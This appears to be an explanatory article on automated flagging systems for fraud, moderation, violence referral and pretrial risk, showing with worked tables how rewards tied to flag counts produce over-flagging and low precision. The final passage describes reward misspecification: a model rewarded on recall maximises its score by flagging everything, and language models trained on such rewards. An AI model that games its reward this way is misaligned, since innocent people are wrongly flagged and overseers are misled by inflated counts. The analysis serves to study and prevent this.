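# AI systems rewarded for flagging more suspects: how they over-flag and how to limit it

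## What it means to reward a system for flagging more

A flagging system is software that checks many people, accounts, claims or items and marks some of them as suspicious. Each mark is a flag. Benefit agencies use such systems to look for fraud, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies to spot users who may be planning violence. A target is a case that really is what the system looks for, such as a fraudulent claim. The operator is the agency, company or contractor that runs the system and acts on its flags.

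A system almost always flags some innocent cases and misses some guilty ones, and its designers have to decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other. If the system's training, or the operator's budget and reputation, depends on finding more, that decision shifts toward flagging more, and the number of flagged cases tends to grow faster than the number of guilty ones among them. People can then mistake the growth in flags for a worsening problem and take it as a reason to search harder.

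### From score to consequence

Most of these systems follow the same steps. A model gives each case a score, often an estimated probability that the case is a target. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the system flags every case that scores above it. The flag then triggers an action, for example a caseworker opens the file, a post is removed, or the police get a message.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this kind on Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for while they wait for their first benefit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record, the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing a risk rating or knowing that a model sent the case. DWP mixes in a randomly drawn control group, which serves as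 a random check sample. An operator investigates the cases in such a sample, whatever their score, to learn what the system misses and what random selection alone would find.

On Facebook and Instagram, a flag can lead to a post being removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals for breaking the rules at under 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced that quarter. About one removal in ten was a mistake.

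OpenAI looks for signs of planned violence in ChatGPT conversations. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a process in which automated tools flag a conversation and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban. The overturn rate is the share of contested flags or penalties that reviewers reverse.

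### A worked example

Take 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Five standard measures come straight out of these cells.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
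|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of targets in the whole population screened | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Recall | Share of all targets that get flagged | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-targets that get flagged | 4,950 / 99,000 = 5% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flags that fall on targets | 800 / 5,750 = 13.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | Recall divided by false positive rate: how much likelier a target is to be flagged than a non-target | 80% / 5% = 16 |

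The model catches 80% of fraud, but only about 13.9% of the people it flags committed fraud. These two rates are easy to confuse. The second is lower mostly because fraud is rare here, so the 5% of honest people the model wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of dishonest people it catches.

The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous. The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority (PSFA) sets standards for government fraud staff. Its *Standard for Fraud Detection Practitioners* (2025) defines the rate as "the percentage of false positives or cases incorrectly flagged as potential fraud", without specifying the denominator. In the example, the rate is 5% if the denominator is honest claims and 86% if it is flags. An auditor who receives a false positive rate should first ask for the denominator.

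A system with a precision of 13.9% can still be useful. About one flagged file in seven involves fraud, against one in a hundred files picked at random, so a flag is nearly fourteen times as good as a random pick. This example is generous compared with at least one real system, since DWP puts its model at around three times better than the random control group. That ratio alone doesn't reveal the model's precision, which would be 3% with a base rate of 1% and 30% with a base rate of 10%. Whether 4,950 wrong flags are tolerable depends on what follows them, because a quick look at a file that the claimant never hears about does little harm, while a frozen payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

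Meta's figures look far better than the 13.9%, but they count removals, at the end of the chain, while the 13.9% counts flags before anyone has looked at them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Volume matters too, because Meta's 2025 figure for wrong removals, under 0.1% of all content, leaves room for up to 100 million mistakes in every 100 billion pieces of content.

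### Why designers favour recall

A missed target can become major news. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After human review the company banned the account, but it saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. After the shooting, Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister. By then OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible", so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police. The company also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically. O'Leary did not say whether this would lead to more or less flagging,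 but few people would expect the company to flag less after such a meeting.

When DWP's model flagged a request that a caseworker then approved, the median delay was one day, according to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). If each of the 4,950 honest claimants in the worked example waited one extra day, their combined delay would be more than thirteen years. Hardly anyone would complain about a single day, though, and ministers rarely call meetings about wrong flags.

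Often nobody outside the operator can count the wrong flags. Meta did not publish a global precision figure until December 2025. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that DWP staff in Britain rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years. But DWP will not disclose how widely it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest claimants it also flagged. Claimants appeal through the ordinary process whether or not the model flagged them, which makes it harder to get an overturn rate for the model alone.

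A single wrong flag does get noticed when it is frightening enough. Police drew guns on a Baltimore teenager who was holding only a bag of chips while waiting for a ride home after football practice, according to Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education later called for more training with the technology, after finding that the system had flagged the student's hand movement, rather than the bag, as a threat. A high school in Pennsylvania switched off a different AI weapons detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

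A preference for recall is often right. If a miss can kill people and a wrong flag takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a sensible designer accepts many wrong flags. The preference becomes dangerous when the people who set the cut-off can see the consequences of only one kind of error.

### Four ways a flagged set grows

The simplest way to get more flags is to lower the cut-off. Suppose the operator in the worked example lowers it until the model catches 90% of fraudulent claims and flags 10% of honest ones. Flags rise from 5,750 to 10,800. Only 100 of the 5,050 extra flags, the marginal flags, fall on fraudulent claims, a precision of 2%. Precision across all flags falls less sharply, from 13.9% to 8.3%, which obscures how poor the marginal flags are, so they need to be judged separately from the ones the operator already had.

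Checking each person against more indicators has a similar effect and draws less attention. PSFA passes on a list of 16 signs of fraud by an organisation's own staff, including refusal to take leave, financial stress, personal stress such as a divorce, and a strong sense of entitlement. If each sign fitted 5% of honest employees, independently of the others, 56% of honest employees would show at least one. The figure would be lower in practice because real signs overlap, and a decent model weighs the signs together instead of treating any one as enough. Still, an operator that keeps adding signs and lets any of them trigger a flag will eventually flag most of the staff.

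The operator can also follow more links. A hop is one step along a recorded link, such as a phone call or shared address, from one person to another. If each of the 5,750 flagged claims shares an address or phone number with three others, one hop can add as many as 17,250 more claims, whatever their scores. There can be good reason to follow links. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public, and a link between the two accounts might have exposed it sooner.

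A wider definition of the offence is the hardest change to notice, because it can make the figures look better. PSFA separates fraud, which requires intent, from error, which does not. Suppose a fifth of the 4,950 honest claimants with flags had made an innocent mistake on the form. If the operator starts to count mistakes as targets, 990 false flags become true ones and precision rises from 13.9% to 31.1%, even though no more fraudsters have been caught. The operator can also argue for searching more widely, because there is now much more to find.

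### The count and the harm

None of these changes guarantees less fraud or less violence. The number flagged is a stand-in for harm prevented, and the hazard is that a system or an operator can raise that number without preventing more harm. This is a problem of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system rewarded for a measurable substitute will get better at producing the substitute.

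The substitute also appears in official guidance. The first item on PSFA's suggested dashboard is a "fraud detection rate", defined as the share of all transactions flagged, including false positives. Its advice on action plans lists "an increase in detection rates" among the possible signs of success. By the dashboard's definition, the model in the worked example scores 5.75%, and the version with the looser cut-off scores 10.8%. A perfect detector, which flagged only the 1,000 fraudulent claims, would score 1%. The same advice also lists fewer fraud incidents and the frequency of false positives, and the standard warns that acting on a false positive can damage reputations. An operator that tracked all of this would have a reasonable picture of performance, but there is a risk that an operator will report only the fraud detection rate.

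Companies also rely on counts. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no number of arrests or charges, and no number of users or conversations behind the referrals. OpenAI linked to news reports on two cases. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers; his lawyer denies his guilt. The two cases could be a small sample of many successes or the best OpenAI had.

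Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) likewise announced the removal of over 159 million scam ads in 2025. The total could be just as large even if scammers had posted far more ads than the year before and users had seen more of them than ever. Meta's prevalence figures, which use labelled samples to estimate how common violating content is, measure the harm more directly.

Estimated annual fraud in Universal Credit advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. DWP said the model had "contributed to more than halving" the problem. Trendall reported that the department's top official later told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that the department's wider control improvements had indirectly prevented much more. The cost of building and running the model is not public. The model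 can therefore be three times better than chance and still account for only a small part of the fall in fraud.

### Over-flagging by the model and by the organisation

Too many flags can come from the model or from the people who run it, and the two look alike from outside. A model over-flags because of its training if that training rewarded catches and penalised wrong flags only lightly. Its scores are then too high, so any operator using the same cut-off would get the same excess flags, and a better contract would not fix the model. An organisation over-flags because of its incentives if the scores are sound but its staff or contractors gain from volume, for instance through payment per flag. This gives them a reason to lower the cut-off, follow more links or stretch the definition of a suspect, and retraining the model would not remove that reason.

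DWP found a fault in its model, which was more likely to flag claimants in some older age groups than those aged 35 to 44, even though its flags on the older claimants were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. OpenAI changed its organisation's rules. Its detector had already flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and the company rewrote the referral criteria that its staff apply to such flags. False positives can also have causes other than training and incentives. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

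An auditor can separate the model's effect from the operator's by giving two operators the same scores and comparing what they flag, or by swapping the model while keeping the operator and its rules the same. The two effects are rarely fully separable, because models learn from what operators did before. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past requests and counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment. If staff have a reason to confirm too many suspicions, the next model will learn from those confirmations as if they were all correct.

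## Estimating how rare the target is and what a flag is worth

The model in the worked example is 16 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one, yet only 13.9% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, connects the two figures. An operator can use it to estimate roughly what share of flags will be correct before anyone reviews a claim.

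### From base rate to precision

Flags fall on two kinds of people. The share of the population that is both guilty and flagged is the base rate times recall. The share that is innocent and flagged is the rest of the population times the false positive rate. Precision is the guilty share of all those flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

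In the example that is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing guilty flags by innocent ones gives:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 16 gives 16 to 99. Out of every 115 flagged claims, 16 are fraudulent, which is again 13.9%. Recall and the false positive rate affect precision only through their ratio, so a model that caught 8% of fraud and flagged 0.5% of honest claims would have the same precision while finding a tenth as much fraud.

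When targets are rare, precision is almost proportional to the base rate. If only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, the model's precision would be 7.4%, and if 2% were, it would be 24.6%. An operator whose estimate of the base rate could be off by a factor of two is nearly as uncertain about the precision, and should calculate it for both the lowest and the highest plausible base rate. The best estimate of the base rate comes from checking a random sample. Past investigations are a poor guide because those cases were chosen for looking suspicious.

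### How strong a flag has to be

The formula also works backwards. An operator can choose the precision it wants and solve for the likelihood ratio it needs:

required likelihood ratio = wanted odds / odds before the flag

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applied this to the tools that US courts use to assess more than a million defendants a year before trial. The outcome of interest is an arrest for a violent felony while the defendant is free, which happens in 2–5% of cases in most places. At 3%, the odds before a flag are 3 to 97, so for a flag to be right half the time, its likelihood ratio must be 97/3, or about 32. The table gives the required ratio for other combinations.

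| Wanted precision | Base rate 1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 99 | 49 | 32.3 | 19 | 9.0 |
| 75% | 297 | 147 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| 90% | 891 | 441 | 291 | 171 | 81 |

Current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. The clearest evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk score, because the news organisation ProPublica published individual scores and outcomes from Broward County, Florida. Among 4,743 defendants, Pollanen found that the "high risk" flag for violence had a recall of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Its precision was 47%, but that dataset uses a broader definition of violent reoffending, with a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same flag would be right 12% of the time. A court that detained everyone with such a flag would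 lock up eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it.

Pollanen chose the 50% benchmark because it matches "more likely than not", but it has no special standing in law. US federal law requires "clear and convincing" evidence that a defendant is dangerous. In a survey, federal judges put that standard at about 75%, which would need a ratio of 97.

The base rate is hard to estimate because courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release. If judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher than the recorded rate. A higher base rate lowers the ratio a tool needs, so using the recorded rate makes the analysis less conservative, not more conservative as Pollanen says. Pollanen's better reply is that doubling the base rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, well above anything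 the tools achieve.

The bound doesn't rule out 50% precision, because a stricter cut-off would raise the likelihood ratio. But for the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, Pollanen expects that a cut-off strict enough to reach 50% precision would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

Validation studies often report only the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. The AUC doesn't change when targets become rarer, so reporting it alone hides the drop in precision. By Pollanen's estimates, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half the population are targets and about 10% when 3% are. An auditor needs recall and the false positive rate at the cut-off actually used.

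### Why rescaling the scores cannot help

When a model's scores are too high, developers often recalibrate them so that, for example, about 30% of the cases scored at 30% really are targets. This is worth doing, but it won't make the flags more accurate.

Pollanen's proof takes a few lines. Recalibration normally keeps cases in the same order. If claim A scored higher than claim B before, it still does, so every claim above the old cut-off is also above the matching point on the new scale. The system flags the same claims, with the same recall, the same false positive rate and therefore the same likelihood ratio. (Some methods give neighbouring cases the same score, which can blur the order slightly but adds no information.)

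Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to a group of claims of which 14% are fraudulent. Changing the score to 0.14 makes it more accurate, and a caseworker who sees it may treat the claimants better, but it doesn't change which claimants are in the group. If the operator leaves the cut-off at 0.5 while the scores shrink, the system will flag fewer claims, just as it would if the operator raised the cut-off on the old scale. Improving the likelihood ratio requires better evidence about each case.

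### What the extra flags are worth

The likelihood ratio depends on both the model and its cut-off, and loosening the cut-off usually lowers the ratio. Suppose the operator in the worked example is embarrassed by a missed fraud and loosens the cut-off until recall reaches 95%, which raises the false positive rate to 20%.

| | Original cut-off | Looser cut-off | Marginal flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 5,750 | 20,750 | 15,000 |
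| Fraudulent | 800 | 950 | 150 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 19,800 | 14,850 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 4.75 | 1 |

The operator could truthfully announce that missed fraud had fallen by three quarters, from 200 cases to 50, and that flagged claims were still more than four times as likely to be fraudulent as claims picked at random. But the 15,000 additional flags contain 150 frauds, or 1%, and picking 15,000 of the 100,000 claims at random would have found about as many.

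This follows from the marginal likelihood ratio, which is the gain in recall divided by the rise in the false positive rate. Here both go up by 15 percentage points, so the ratio is 1, and a newly flagged claim is no more likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random from all claims. The model still does better than chance among the claims it originally left unflagged, since only 0.2% of those were fraudulent. But so little fraud remains among them that each further case takes 100 investigations, compared with about seven before.

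Even the 1% is an average over a wide band of scores. Loosening the cut-off to 90% recall, as described earlier, adds 5,050 flags at 2% precision. Going on to 95% adds another 9,950 flags, of which 50 are frauds, a precision of 0.5%. Anyone approving a looser cut-off should ask for these figures in small steps. How far to loosen it depends on how much harm a missed fraud and a false flag each do.

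### Counting coincidences

An operator that wants stronger evidence may collect more facts about each person and flag anyone who matches enough indicators. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculated how often innocent people would be flagged this way by chance. A system might use 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, each with a 0.5% probability of fitting an innocent person, and flag anyone who matches at least 15.

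The rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000 indicators, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose them. With so many possible sets, mistakes can still happen even though the chance of matching 15 particular indicators, named in advance, is only 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35.

A better calculation starts from the average number of indicators an innocent person matches by chance, which is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, so an innocent person has a 0.0226% chance of matching at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

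Whether 226 false flags is a lot depends on how many targets there are. Suppose the rule catches 80% of them. If 1% of the million people were benefit cheats, it would flag 8,000 of them along with the 226 innocent people, and its precision (the share of flags that are right) would be 97%. If the targets were ten would-be bombers, it would flag eight of them along with the 226 innocent people, and its precision would be 3.4%.

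The rule also flags more innocent people as the data grows, even if the cut-off stays the same. If the operator doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and still requires 15 matches, the average innocent person matches 10, and more than 83,000 in a million reach 15. The operator can raise the requirement as the data grows, but Pollanen shows that this delays the problem for less time than one might expect. In an example of border screening where the data grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller meets a requirement of three matches after 2.7 years and ten after 5.7 years.

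The figure of 226 assumes that one match doesn't make another more likely. Real matches cluster, because someone who works nights near a high-crime area will repeatedly match on location. Clustering usually makes high totals more common. Pollanen checked this with 15 indicators in census records of 30,162 people, treating everyone as innocent. The effect in those data was modest. When the rule required four to seven matches, it flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the Poisson calculation predicted, and when it required eight, it flagged slightly fewer than predicted.

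The calculation also treats people as independent. Pollanen argues that shared events, such as a mass gathering, would raise false alerts further. That would happen if the events raised each person's chance of matching, but dependence between people doesn't by itself change the expected number of false alerts. It makes the total vary more, with few false alerts on most days and a great many on some.

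Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system, and many modern models weigh indicators instead of counting them. The figure of 226 is a warning about one kind of rule, and real agencies could do much better or worse.

### People with more on file

Some people leave many more traces in official records than others, for instance because the police patrol their streets more often. Pollanen's 2025 paper compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system has 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching a resident of the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance of matching a resident of the heavily watched one. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second.

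A fourfold difference in exposure has produced a 23-fold difference in wrong flags. Residents of the lightly watched neighbourhood match half an indicator on average and rarely reach three, while residents of the other match two on average and many reach three by chance.

Requiring more matches for a flag reduces wrong flags in both places but increases the ratio between them. In the census data, the group with the most matches on average had 2.5 times as many as the group with the fewest. Its members were 4 times as likely to reach three matches and 15 times as likely to reach five. Pollanen also reports a ratio of 107 for seven matches, but that depends on a single flagged person among the 1,399 in the less exposed group. The indicators included marriage, overtime and high income, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence about whom the authorities watch.

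Extra records also make a flag less informative. In an example from the 2026 paper, two groups offend at the same rate of 3%, and a tool that counts ten risk markers catches 62.4% of offenders in each. Among people who would not offend, each marker appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed one. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one, and precision falls from 64% to 11%. A judge would be badly wrong to give a "high risk" label the same weight for defendants from both groups.

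That example assumes that offenders have similar records in both groups. If offenders in the more policed group also collect more markers, as seems likely, Pollanen finds that the gap in precision shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The Broward County data fit this pattern but don't prove its cause. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants on average, and a false positive rate 2.9 times as high. An operator could equalise false positive rates by requiring more markers in the more policed group, but would then miss more of that group's offenders, because the records are less useful for distinguishing them from non-offenders.

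### Test sets that are half guilty

Developers often test detectors on balanced sets, in which about half the cases are targets, because a test with 1% targets needs a huge number of cases to measure recall. Balanced sets are fine for measuring recall and the false positive rate, but they give a much higher precision than the detector will have in use when targets are rare.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The test set contained 2,332 messages, all written by language models, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. About half were harmful. On the English messages, precision ranged from 95.7% to 100% across six categories of harm.

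The lowest figure was for social engineering, manipulating people into giving up money, information or access. The service caught 92.5% of those messages and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 21.5. In a balanced set, the odds that a message is harmful are about 1 to 1 before it is flagged, so nearly all flags are right. If 1% of a platform's messages were harmful, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and precision would be 18%. Precision would be about 35% for bullying and 36% for recruiting money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts.

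In the other three categories, the service made no false flags, so its measured precision was 100%. But each category had fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct on a platform where 1% of messages are harmful.

The harmless messages in this test deliberately resembled harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false flags. But recall fell to 67.9% on a small group of messages from a model family that the researchers had kept out of the main set, which suggests that real people's messages might be harder to catch. A company that the vendor had engaged to arrange the study paid for it, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control. The study advises platforms to measure false positives on their own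 traffic, which seems to be the only figure they could rely on, given how much precision varies.

Other detectors behave as the formula predicts. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one with an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets. In one dataset, every item was a target, so any detector would have scored 100%. On a third dataset, where 10.5% of items were targets, precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted.

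The base rate can change which detector looks best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a combination of several detectors of AI-generated images with a single detector. The combination has a false positive rate 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, its precision is 12.8%, against 56.5% for the single detector. Its small gain in recall hardly makes up for the lower precision.

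### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into this problem with real welfare applicants. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer applications and find something wrong in a larger share of them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected annual savings of €2.4 million and expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection.

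The city was unusually careful. It chose a type of model whose reasoning its staff could inspect, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. It also gave its code and results to journalists, which is why we know so much about what went wrong.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. In 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had objected that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm disproportionate.

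Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Among the training cases, a score of 0.56 may have meant a better than even chance that something was wrong, but it would mean a lower chance in a population where problems are rarer. Suppose the scores were accurate for a set in which half the cases were positive, and only the base rate changed, falling to 7%. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.56 would then mean a chance of about 9%.

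Early tests showed the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training cases until the difference largely disappeared. Internal testing suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications.

The pilot led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its hit rate was barely different from the caseworkers'. The model was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, and was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, citing bias. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

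Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising it. A higher cut-off would probably have reduced the number of flags, but it is less clear that the hit rate would have improved enough to justify the system. The newsroom's published figures for the original model, before the city reweighted the data, imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 for Dutch applicants and 1.35 for others. About 60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were correct, but 47% of the Dutch applicants in that dataset were positive to begin with. At a base rate of 7%, a ratio of 1.7 means that 11% of flags would be correct. The 7% is only a stand-in for the true rate, since caseworkers miss some errors and suspect some people wrongly, but a model this weak would have performed poorly at any plausible base rate.

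### When a flag is only a lead

The *Researchworthiness* entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register stresses that the algorithm "only advises". One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Amsterdam could therefore answer complaints about wrong flags by arguing that low precision is harmless, because a flag is just a lead and people discard the bad ones.

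Bayes' rule supports this argument up to a point, because a second check multiplies the odds again. In the worked example, a flag raises the odds of fraud to 16 to 99. If a caseworker then looks at fresh evidence and is ten times as likely to confirm a fraudulent claim as an honest one, the odds rise to 160 to 99, and 62% of confirmed cases are fraudulent. But the second check adds very little if the caseworker sees only the facts that produced the score, or trusts the score.

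So low precision does little harm when the check is quick, claimants don't notice it, and nothing happens to them unless it finds real evidence. If staff spend ten minutes on each file, then at 13.9% precision they spend a little over an hour for each fraud they find. For the 15,000 marginal flags, they would spend nearly 17 hours per fraud, and the department would probably have better uses for their time even though no claimant was harmed.

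The argument fails when the check itself harms the person being checked. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and visit them at home, sometimes without warning, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city acknowledges in its Algorithm Register entry that people who are entitled to welfare are sometimes investigated and that this can be unpleasant for them.

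Air travel raises the same issue on a much larger scale. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the EU's screening of passenger records will inevitably flag many innocent travellers, however accurate the algorithm, and puts their rights to privacy and an effective legal remedy at risk. The EU's Court of Justice allows the screening and relies partly on human review to catch mistakes. A reviewer can clear an innocent traveller only after going through that person's data.

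A flag in a pretrial detention case is hardly a "lead", because a judge may rely on it within the same hearing. Pollanen recommends that courts stop using "high risk for violence" labels to support high-confidence detention decisions when the labels' precision is below 20%. By the paper's estimates, that would rule out that use at every usual base rate.

A flag's worth also depends on what would happen without it. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home, so using even a weak flag to choose whom to visit would have spared many people an intrusion. By 2023, caseworkers read the applications instead, and Smart Check sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers did, with about the same success.

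## Choosing what the model is trained to maximise

Training adjusts a model to increase a number called the reward. If the reward goes up with every extra flag, the model will learn to flag too much. Over-flagging that comes from training is harder to notice than over-flagging from a loose cut-off, which an operator can tighten again.

### The value of one more flag

Suppose a model has flagged some cases and could flag one more, which has probability p of being a target. Whether flagging it increases the reward depends on how the reward is calculated.

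If the reward is recall, a correct flag raises it and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, which has 1,000 fraudulent claims, flagging a claim that has probability p of being fraudulent raises expected recall by p/1,000. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by flagging all 100,000 claims.

Rewarding precision alone makes the model flag too few claims. An extra flag raises precision only if p is higher than the model's current precision, so the best policy is to flag only the most suspicious claim.

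Developers often use the F1 score to balance the two. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low, and it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × hits / (flags + targets)

An extra flag adds one to the bottom of this fraction and, on average, p to the hits. F1 therefore rises only if p is more than half the current F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived that the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1 if the scores are accurate probabilities. In the worked example F1 is 23.7%, so an extra flag raises it only if the claim has more than an 11.9% chance of being fraudulent.

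A developer can also set explicit prices, with a reward of b points for each hit and a cost of c points for each false flag. The expected gain from one more flag is p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive only if:

p > c / (b + c)

If a model gains 9 points per hit and loses 1 per false flag, a flag raises its expected score when the chance of being right is above 10%. At 99 points per hit, that threshold falls to 1%. A penalty for each missed target has the same effect as a bonus for each hit, because each hit avoids the penalty.

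The table applies these rewards to the cut-offs from the worked example.

| | Flags | Recall | F1 | Points at 9 to 1 | Points at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 5,750 | 80% | 23.7% | 2,250 | 74,250 |
| Looser | 10,800 | 90% | 15.3% | −1,800 | 79,200 |
| Looser still | 20,750 | 95% | 8.7% | −11,250 | 74,250 |
| Flag everyone | 100,000 | 100% | 2.0% | −90,000 | 0 |

The original cut-off scores best under both F1 and the 9-to-1 penalties. The next cut-off scores best under the 99-to-1 penalties, because the extra flags it adds are right 2% of the time, above the 1% required, while those beyond it are right only 0.5% of the time. Penalising misses heavily can therefore justify quite a wide search, but the search still has a limit as long as false flags carry some penalty.

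F1 is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it sets a lower threshold for flagging when the model is worse. Lipton and colleagues show that a completely uninformative model maximises its F1 by flagging everything. At a base rate of 1%, flagging every claim gives an F1 of just under 2%. The threshold is half of that, just under 1%, so even a claim picked at random clears it. Under a 9-to-1 weighting, the same model would do best to flag nobody. The F1 threshold also never rises above 50%, so F1 is a poor target for a system whose flags need to be probably right, as in a detention hearing.

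Other ways of combining precision and recall can set an even lower bar for flagging. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the rule for a score proportional to precision multiplied by recall. Under that score, the bar is half the precision, which would be 7% at the original cut-off in the worked example.

### Experiments with recall as the reward

Several research teams have trained language models on rewards of this kind. The models look up chemical facts, criticise text, answer medical questions or name emotions. None flags people, so they are only analogues of a fraud detector. They are useful because each task has an answer key that makes false positives easy to count, whereas a benefit agency has no complete list of its fraudsters.

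In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, such as a database of molecular weights. Each question came with a list of the calls it needed, 3.15 on average. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one test, the reward was recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made. They skipped the usual initial training on worked solutions so that it wouldn't lessen the effects of any flaw in the reward.

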